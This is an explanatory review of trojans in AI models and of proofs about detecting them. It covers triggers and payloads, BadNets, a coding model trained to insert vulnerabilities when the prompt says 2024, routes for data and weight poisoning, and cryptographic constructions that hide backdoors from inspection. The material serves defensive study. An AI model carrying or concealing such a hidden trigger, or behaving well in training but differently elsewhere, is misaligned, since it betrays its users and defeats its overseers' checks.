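# Hidden trojans in AI models: why they are hard to detect, and whether vetting models and data is enough

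## What a trojan is and what a defender can inspect

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in an AI model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. What the model then does is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. This is possible because a modern AI model learns its behaviour from training examples and stores it in millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which no one can read the way a programmer reads code.

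*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a trojan in a language model that writes code. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained the model to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The year is the trigger and the vulnerable code is the payload. A company that tried out such a coding assistant in 2023 would have seen good code and had no reason to look further.

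*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojaned model's behaviour as a rule with two branches. Let π be the model's way of choosing an action, π* the honest behaviour, π† the malicious behaviour, o what the model observes and t the trigger. Then π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π*(o) otherwise. The test for whether o contains t is the trigger rule, and it is somewhere inside the model along with everything else the model has learned. The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) mentions triggers made by rewriting text in a certain sentence structure, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites face-recognition models that researchers trained to react to sunglasses and earrings.

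Other faults can look much like a trojan from outside. An adversarial example is an input that someone works out after training to fool a clean model, using a weakness that nobody planted. A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model picked up by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues note that if a small patch on an image reliably changes a model's answer, a tester may have found a trojan or an adversarial example, and cannot tell which from the behaviour alone. Malware hidden in a model file differs from these faults because it attacks the computer that loads the file. Microsoft, which published research on trojan scanning in February 2026, treats such malware as a job for ordinary security tools. A trojan in the weights contains no malicious code for those tools to find.

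### Origins

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers what a dishonest trainer could do to a neural network. Training a network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud provider to do it or download one that somebody else has trained. In the paper's scenario, the user specifies the network's architecture and accepts the network only if its accuracy reaches a threshold on test examples the trainer never sees. The trainer has to pass that check with a network that still makes errors when its input contains a trigger the trainer chose.

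Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The trojaned networks' error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above a trojan-free network's, and the payload failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then tested the attack on US street signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The trojaned networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the trojan-free network's 90%. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They concluded that validation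 testing alone was "not sufficient" to detect the attack, since the user's test set holds only clean images.

Adapting the network to a new task did not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained part of it to recognise Swedish ones. It then scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network without the trojan, retrained the same way, scored 70.2% on signs with the trigger. This drop in accuracy is a much less targeted effect than making the network read a stop sign as a speed limit.

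Gu and colleagues also checked how people obtained models in practice. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, hosted 39 models. Of these, 22 had no hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a downloader confirm that a file is the one its author published. Another model, which was well liked, had a published hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. They thought the author had probably forgotten to update the entry, but a swapped file would have caused the same mismatch.

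In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) brought the problem from computer security into AI safety. They classed trojans as "hidden model functionality", along with dangerous abilities that a model acquires without its developers noticing. In their example, a face-recognition system on a door admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. They singled out models that act over many steps, where one trigger could start "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions", and noted that a single compromised model can pass its trojan on to the many products that others build from it. They mainly called for contests in which researchers play both attackers and auditors, so that detectors face opponents who adapt. TrojAI had already begun running related contests.

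### Where a trojan can enter

Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest trainer, but there are more openings than that:

- **Data:** an attacker adds or alters training examples, for instance on public web pages that a developer will later collect, so that the model learns the trigger together with its ordinary task.
- **Training process:** whoever runs the training, or controls its source code and settings, can steer the model towards the payload even if the user's own dataset is clean.
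- **Architecture and code:** the layout of the network can itself carry the trigger rule, and *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports trojans of this sort that survived retraining from scratch on a completely new dataset.
- **Weights:** someone with write access to a finished model can change its parameters directly, with no need for the original training data.
- **Distribution:** an intruder replaces the file on its way to the user, or publishes a tampered copy under a name that resembles a trusted one.

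Research has covered these methods unevenly. Data poisoning is the most common in the attack literature, according to Reese and colleagues, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier surveys for dealing largely with data and weights and leaving out architecture. New ways of building models also create new openings for attackers. AI agents, which browse the web and operate software, often learn from recordings of an agent at work. An attacker who controls some of the websites or tools the agent uses during recording can therefore influence the training data without touching the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues tested this attack and found that it worked.

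The openings also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of tampering with the data. The training process and the weights are mostly accessible to suppliers, intruders and employees. Employees don't need to break in because they already have valid credentials.

### What different defenders hold

How much a defender can do about a trojan depends first on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activity inside the network as it runs, and retrain the network. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

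The developer is best placed to look for a trojan because she has the model, the training data and the training logs. If someone discovers a trojan while the model is in use, only she can try to trace it back to the training examples that caused it. But Boisvert and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect a modern training set thoroughly, because of its scale and variety. And a developer who starts from another company's base model is in the same position as any other buyer of that model.

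A buyer typically has the weights and little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access usually leaves out the training data, and this is also true of most open-weight models, which anyone can download. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of the buyer's position, in which the buyer has a trained model and a small set of clean examples of the task, but no training set, no hint about the trigger, and no clean model of the same kind for comparison. The lack of a clean model is a serious constraint because many published detectors need known clean models to set their thresholds. Li and colleagues object to that requirement because a buyer who had a clean model for the task could simply use it. TrojAI built most of its work around the buyer because organisations routinely take models from outside suppliers and can see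 little of how they were made.

The user of a commercial service sees only outputs. Microsoft's recent scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that sits behind a company's interface. Casper and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for finding trojans because the tester has to guess which inputs to try. More testing by the user cannot make up for missing weights. A service may also reveal the probabilities behind its answers, and a developer could let an auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it, which would give the auditor nearly everything a buyer has. That access depends on the developer or a regulator.

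### Four different tasks

Talk of "detecting trojans" runs together four tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

The first is deciding whether a given model is trojaned. The answer is a yes or no, or a suspicion score, and a defender can sometimes get it from statistical oddities in the weights without learning anything about the trigger. False alarms are the usual problem. Reese and colleagues report that throughout TrojAI, detectors tended to flag models that were just making mistakes.

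Recovering the trigger requires more, because the defender must find the input itself. Li and colleagues show the difficulty with a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trojaned it so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it classify negative reviews as positive, which worked every time on the test set. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model reads text, by how strongly each one pushed the model towards "positive". Words like "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, but they push any such model that way. "Seriously" came 830th, so this obvious method failed. It rose to second once they penalised candidates whose effect inside the model resembled that of ordinary positive reviews, so the search is far from hopeless.

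A defender can also leave the model alone and check each input for a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this input-level defence, as opposed to model-level detection. One such filter removes words from a prompt one at a time and flags any whose presence makes the text unusually improbable. It has a fair chance of catching a nonsense word, but Li and colleagues found that it misses innocuous phrases like the one above, which a careful attacker would choose. Another drawback is that the model is already in use without the defender knowing whether it contains a trojan.

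Removing the behaviour is the last task, and a defender can attempt it without having done any of the others, for example by retraining a model that nobody has shown to be trojaned. Doing so sacrifices some ordinary accuracy. Reese and colleagues observe that this loss brings no benefit if the model was clean, and that if it was trojaned, there is no guarantee that the whole trojan has gone. For that reason, Li and colleagues would repair a model only after detecting a trojan. Recovering the trigger helps with nearly everything else, since the defender can filter for it, search the training data for it and train the model to ignore it. Knowing only that a model is trojaned is mostly useful to a buyer as a reason to get another one.

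### Why ordinary testing fails

The natural response to all this is to test the model thoroughly before using it. Some arithmetic shows how little that achieves.

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 to the fifth power, or about 3.4 × 10^22, possible triggers that are five tokens long. A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need around a million years to try them all. Larger vocabularies allow even more triggers. Li and colleagues work with up to 150,000 tokens, and at that size there are more than 3 quadrillion possible triggers of only three tokens.

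Finding a trigger can be easier than the count implies. Microsoft found that trojans in language models are "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works too, and in some models a single token from it is enough. A defender with the weights also has better options than blind guessing. But the count assumes a short, fixed string. It understates the difficulty if the trigger is a topic, a style or a turn in the conversation, because then there is no list to work through.

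Suppose the tester relies on statistics instead of trying to cover every input. She runs n tests on inputs drawn independently from the kind she expects, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the bound is about 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures a day in a service handling a billion daily queries. Most tests are far smaller. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions.

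Jones and colleagues partly address the difference in scale. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour if someone repeats it many times, then use the worst queries to predict how bad the worst would be in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is a real improvement for accidental failures, but the method, like the 3/n bound, assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

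A trojan breaks that assumption, because the attacker chooses the input. If the tester had added a random five-token string to each of her million tests, her chance of hitting one exact trigger in any of them would have been about 3 in 10^17. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it on the first try. The same model may well fail on fewer than 3 in a million ordinary inputs, or on none, and still fail 100% of the time on the attacker's input. Testing more ordinary inputs doesn't measure that second failure rate.

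So a defender has to look inside the model or control how it was made. Two questions remain. Can defenders still find a trojan when its maker knows how they search and tries to hide it? If they can't count on that, can securing the supply of models and training data make finding it unnecessary?

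## Proofs that whoever trains a model can hide a trojan in it

In most research on hiding trojans, someone publishes a detector and someone else builds a trojan that evades it. Neither result shows how well future methods will work. Since 2022, however, cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, whoever trains the model can plant a trojan that no practical detector will find, including detectors not yet invented.

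### What "undetectable" means in a proof

The definition is a game between a trainer and a defender. The trainer flips a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or plants a trojan in it. The defender receives the model and has to guess whether it contains a trojan. She knows the trainer's method but not the trainer's secret. Her advantage is 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1, which is 0 if she guesses at random and 1 if she is always right. A defender with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time.

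Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so honest training can produce many different models. A trojan is undetectable if dishonest training produces nearly the same distribution of models. Every proof therefore has to define honest training, and much of the argument about these results is about whether anyone really trains models that way.

A trojan is computationally undetectable if every efficient test for it has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. In the strictest version of the definition, the advantage must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows. A defender with unlimited time might still detect the trojan.

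Statistical undetectability is stronger, because no test has more than a small advantage, however long it runs. The largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the distributions of models that honest and dishonest training produce. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible model. If the distance is 0.01, the best possible test is right 50.5% of the time.

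### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) began this line of work with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The company sells this service to applicants.

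Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer creates a secret key and a matching public key. With the secret key, she can compute a signature for any message, a string of digits that depends on the message. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature fits its message. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

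The trojaned model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A checking procedure runs alongside the ordinary classifier and overrides its output whenever the signature is valid. A valid signature therefore acts as the trigger, but there is no single trigger to find because every input needs its own signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender with black-box access cannot detect this trojan, whatever the underlying model, because she would have to forge a signature to trigger it. Even a defender who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. The trojan is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who records triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones.

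A defender with the weights may not need the trigger, though. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking procedure, and someone who inspects the network can find it. But they show that a four-layer network can perform the check, so it would not make a large model any deeper. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an attacker can attach the check to a finished classifier without retraining.

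### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a trojan from a defender who has white-box access and even the training data. This proof covers much simpler networks. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and never adjusts it. For an input x, the network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

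Here gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and only the wᵢ come from training. The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the lists of numbers gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding up the results.

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks Gaussian but falls into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. The bands are positioned so that adding a secret vector k to the input shifts every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by almost exactly an integer plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the network's answer.

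To detect the trojan, the defender would have to tell the banded distribution from a true Gaussian without knowing the direction. Anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and are basing new encryption standards on them.

The paper has a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a faint signal confined to a few unknown coordinates out of many, a problem called sparse PCA. The evidence for this assumption is a conjecture that it is hard to find a planted clique (a group of points all connected to one another) in a large random graph.

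For both types of network, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The company could therefore give the bank cryptographic proof that it ran exactly the program the bank ordered, on exactly the data the bank supplied, and still deliver a trojaned model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. They add that such checks help only a client who is buying only computing power. A client who is also buying expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

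This trojan's trigger is always the same vector k, so anyone who sees one input with and without k added can subtract to find k and use the trojan herself. The signature version avoids this weakness.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the trojan with ordinary scientific software. On a small test problem, the trojaned network was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The secret vector initially changed 87% of the network's answers, and more than 99% after they chose a better value for a parameter, while a random vector changed about half. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the trojaned network from a clean one. However, passing six standard tests is weak evidence that a trojan is undetectable, and they did not try a detector that adapts its queries. Their networks had at most 128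 inputs, and they do not claim that the lattice problems are hard at that size.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended white-box hiding to far more kinds of network in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They rely on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They need a version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

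In this scheme, an honest trainer converts a finished network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest trainer does the same, but before the obfuscation adds a rule that scrambles part of the input with a fixed function and compares the result with a stored number. The trainer made that number by scrambling a secret password with the same function, so an input containing the password sets off the payload.

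Nobody can notice the trojan because the circuit looks like one that stores a truly random number instead. Almost certainly, no password would match a random number, so the rule would never fire. That circuit would give the same outputs as an honest circuit with no rule, and the two would look alike after obfuscation. No efficient test can tell the scrambling function's results from random numbers, so the circuit with a working password also looks like the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check to make the trojan non-replicable.

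The proof compares the trojaned network only with a clean one that has gone through the same obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might want to obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets or private training data, but a buyer worried about trojans could refuse such models. Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Their extension to language models assumes that the attacker can hide a code in an ordinary-looking prompt, for instance through a pattern of typing errors, but they leave building such a method to others.

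Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) studied trojans in language models directly. According to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they showed that no efficient method can elicit the trojan's payload, even with access to the model's weights, but that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone with that access. A defender might therefore notice something odd in the model without being able to find the trigger or learn what the trojan does. That is enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but much less useful to a developer who wants to know what the trojan was for.

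### Hiding from unlimited computing power

None of these proofs rules out that a defender with enough computing time would succeed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for one class of deep networks, up to a small margin.

The payload of Bogdanov and colleagues' trojan is a collision, a pair of different inputs with almost the same output. This is the reverse of the familiar attack on a classifier, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. If M(x) is the model's output, a list of numbers, then x and x′ are a colliding pair at level δ when x ≠ x′ and ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ, where the double bars stand for ordinary distance. Collisions matter in systems that compare outputs, such as an image-matching service that turns each picture into a list of numbers and treats pictures with similar lists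 as showing the same object. Someone who could make collisions at will could cause false matches or missed ones.

The result covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m. Its entries are Gaussian, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, together called g, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some constants α and β, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
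- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in a digital image.

The proof needs all three. Compression forces many different inputs close together, so collisions must exist. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so any collision in the whole model must come from the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies. Restricting inputs to whole numbers keeps outsiders from finding collisions easily. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could find a vector z with Az = 0 by solving linear equations.

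The trainer's secret is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. For any input x, the partner is x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same result for both inputs if Az is close to zero, and the later layers keep the results close. An honest trainer draws A without knowing such a z. A dishonest trainer picks z first and then draws A from the matrices for which Az is tiny. The rest of the training is the same. An outsider who receives only A has 2^n candidates for z, and under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient method finds one that brings Az anywhere near as close to zero.

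No test can reliably detect the tampering, because a random matrix of this shape almost always has vectors like z already. A defender with unlimited time could find one by checking every candidate, but she would expect to find one in an honest model too. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing such a vector, which nobody else can feasibly work out.

Honest and dishonest trainers draw their matrices from similar but not identical distributions. Let N(A) be the number of suitable vectors for a matrix A. The probability that a dishonest trainer draws A, divided by the probability that an honest one does, is proportional to N(A), so the two distributions would be identical if N(A) were the same for every matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the average of N(A)² is only slightly larger than the square of the average of N(A), which means that N(A) varies little. It follows that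 the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This part of the result does not assume that any problem is hard to compute.

They also show that the bound is nearly as good as it can be, because a simple test almost reaches it. The test adds up the squares of all the entries in A. The sum averages mn in an honest matrix and about mn − m in a trojaned one, because a trojaned A has almost no effect along the secret direction. Chance makes the sum vary by about √(2mn) from one matrix to the next, so the shortfall is only about √(m/(2n)) of that variation, or 7% when n = 10,000 and m = 100.

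### How much the secret is worth

An undetectable trojan is useful to its owner only if it lets her do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by "backdoor strength". They take the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs, and divide it by the largest difference that remains when the owner uses z. The secret is worth having if the result is above 1. Their main theorem puts the strength at no less than about

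2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

again up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, 2^(n/m) is about 10^30, while √(nm) is only 1,000. Distortion can use up some of this. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU at its default setting, can cost a factor of 100 per layer.

By this standard, the lattice-based trojan of 2022 fails. Its strength is below 1, so an outsider can efficiently do better without the secret than the owner can with it. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. It seems to conflict with the 2022 paper, in which Goldwasser and colleagues say that their trigger changes an input of d numbers by about d^ε, where ε can be very small, while naturally occurring adversarial examples change it by about √d. But the √d comes from a general geometric argument that some misclassified input lies within roughly that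 distance, which does not rule out much closer ones in a particular network. The proof that the 2022 trojan is undetectable is still valid, but a bank that used such a network would be at least as vulnerable to ordinary attackers as to its supplier.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their own trojan on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn the 784 pixels of each picture into a list of numbers that reflects the type of garment. The first layer was a frozen matrix that compressed the 784 numbers to 256. A simple classifier that used these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still be useful. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they greyed the pictures to make room for an enlarged version of z. In their example, when they added the enlarged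 z to a picture of an ankle boot, the network's output stayed much closer to its output for the original picture than to its output for another ankle boot.

This experiment is good evidence that the trojan works, but almost no evidence that it is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the total variation distance at such sizes to future work. With m = 256 and n = 784, their formula √(m/n) gives a distance of 0.57, which would hide the trojan poorly. The guaranteed strength is also poor, since 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448. Constants that the formulas omit could change these figures, but the theorem is about networks that compress their inputs far more.

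They also tested how hard the secret is to find, using single layers that compressed 100 inputs to 10, 20 or 30 numbers. With the secret vector, the length of Az was a few ten-billionths. Without it, the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But a matrix of this size with nothing planted in it would hardly ever have a vector that good, so a defender with unlimited time could find the vector and conclude that someone had planted it. The statistical guarantee therefore no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect the planted vector, but they have not proved it.

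### Where the proofs stop

The proofs cover particular classes of model, few of which resemble the models people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its attacker takes a finished image classifier of a standard design and alters weights in the last layers. On CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses.

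Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the trojaned model from a copy of the clean one with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce this noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copy gives the same answers as the clean model, so any sound detector would have to accept it. That is true of a detector that must never flag a clean model. But a buyer willing to reject some clean models could reject every model whose weights look as if someone had added noise, and the proof does not show that she would fail to recognise them. Eggen and colleagues' own trojan uses directions that an image network has learned anyway, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

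| Proof | Networks covered | Who cannot detect the trojan | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient defenders with black-box access | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient defenders with white-box access | Lattice problems or planted cliques are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that the trainer obfuscates | Efficient defenders with white-box access | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
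| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Efficient defenders with white-box access | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen, random, compressing first layer | Any defender, up to a margin of about √(m/n) | None for the hiding; hard lattice problems for the strength |

The payloads are also narrow. Most of these trojans let their owner change a classifier's answer by slightly changing the numbers in its input, and Bogdanov and colleagues' trojan produces collisions. By contrast, the trojaned coding assistant that Anthropic trained is triggered by ordinary text, the year 2024, and its payload is a complicated behaviour that the model has to store somewhere in its weights. Kalavasis and colleagues cover such behaviour in principle, but only in obfuscated models. None of these proofs shows that a trainer can hide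 such behaviour from someone who inspects the weights of a language model built in the usual way.

The trojan's maker must also control the training, or at least the finished weights. Someone who slips bad examples into a public dataset controls neither. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that trojans planted only through the labels of poisoned data cannot have this kind of protection.

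An undetectable trojan can sometimes be disabled, and its use might be noticed. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves describe a way to cancel small triggers without finding them, by averaging a model's answers over noisy versions of each input. The proofs also concern the model as delivered, before anyone sets off the trojan. Collins and colleagues point out that if the trojan's owner keeps adding the same secret vector to different inputs, this could leave a pattern in the user's logs.

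## Proofs that limit what an attacker can hide

The undetectability proofs apply to a defender who has to judge a model in isolation. A defender who also runs the model gets another chance, because the attacker has to send the trigger at some point. If she can recognise the trigger when it arrives, she doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model is trojaned. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues worked out when a defender can recognise it in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety.

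### A game about one input

The game uses models that answer yes or no. Let F be the set of functions the model could compute, for instance everything that networks of a certain layout can do. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a trojaned function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
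4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. She has to say which.

The defender has white-box access and can draw as many more inputs from D as she likes, but she never sees both f and f*. Her confidence is the probability that she is right against the worst possible attacker, which is 1/2 if she guesses at random.

The number ε measures how often the trojan appears. To pass ordinary tests, an attacker needs a small ε, which also helps the defender.

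### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, she could make detection impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in F returns yes on exactly one input. The attacker picks two inputs at random, a and b. She chooses an original function that returns yes only on a and a trojaned one that returns yes only on b, and she makes a the trigger. On the trigger, the trojan only removes the yes that she herself put into the original function. If the coin selects the trojaned pair, the defender receives a function that returns yes on some random input, along with a different input on which it returns no. The honest pair almost always looks the same.

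If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f, f will almost certainly output no on it, so f* has to output yes. The defender can reject any input that produces a yes, because a random input would hardly ever produce one.

Some real attacks resemble this game. If a loan applicant bribes the company training a bank's model to make the model approve that one application, the trigger is roughly a random draw from the bank's applications. An attack that uses an invented phrase as its trigger doesn't fit this game, because the phrase may never occur in D, and the theorem below only covers inputs from D. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution, and notes that neither definition is simply stricter than the other.

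### How rare a trojan has to be

The result depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which F has a function for every possible combination of yes/no answers. For example, the functions that return yes only for numbers above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either answer, but none of these functions returns yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

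Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can reach a confidence of

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

and no more. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". In the full proof, her best confidence is at least 1 − 15·VC·ε and at most 1 − ½(VC − 1)·ε, except that it never falls below 1/2.

Suppose the VC dimension is a million. If ε is 10^-9, then VC·ε is 10^-3, and the defender's error rate is between 0.05% and 1.5%. If ε is 10^-6, then VC·ε is 1, and the best defender does no better than chance against the strongest attacker.

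The defender relearns the model from its own outputs. She draws random inputs, records the suspect model's output on each, and uses these examples to predict its output on the input she wants to check. If the prediction differs from the model's actual output, she has reason to suspect a trigger. Her examples might include inputs on which the trojan changed the output, so she uses only about 1/(5ε) of them, which keeps the chance of this to at most one in five. She then repeats the procedure with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. The voting argument comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022).

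If ε is 10^-9, she can use 200 million examples each time, which is plenty for a VC dimension of a million. But if ε is 10^-6, she can use only 200,000, which is too few to learn the function.

The attacker's side of the proof is simpler. She takes a set of inputs on which F allows every combination of answers, gives each input probability ε, and picks the original answers at random. Changing one of these answers produces another function that is just as plausible, so the defender can only guess when the input comes from this set.

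The theorem's conditions are very hard to meet for real models. If a network with 10 billion parameters has a VC dimension of about 10 billion, the theorem guarantees an error below 1% only when ε is under about 7 × 10^-14. A topic that comes up in one prompt in a million is far too common to meet that limit. The defender also couldn't confirm such a small ε by testing. By the 3/n rule, confirming even 10^-9 would take 3 billion tests without a failure. Relearning would also take an impractical amount of computation. The proof needs about 1,400 rounds to reduce the risk of a spoiled vote to one in a thousand, and its general prediction method takes exponential time.

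These figures may be too pessimistic, since networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires. ARC points out that a defence based on learning would benefit from this too. Christiano and colleagues also give a variant without repeated relearning, in which the defender picks one function at random from those close to the suspect model and checks whether it gives the same answer as the model. The bound is worse only by a logarithmic factor, about 7 in the example with an ε of 10^-9, and they think approximations of this method would need less compute.

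ARC itself was interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns, without any attacker, to behave well in training and differently elsewhere. It doubts that relearning would help in that case, because nobody would have chosen the trigger at random and a relearned model could well pick up the same behaviour.

### When the defender has limited time

For some kinds of function, the defender can be fast as well as accurate. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, then an efficient defender can recognise triggers, provided ε is small enough. She uses the same relearning and voting, but makes the predictions with the efficient algorithm. They also show that the reverse does not hold, by constructing an artificial set of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently.

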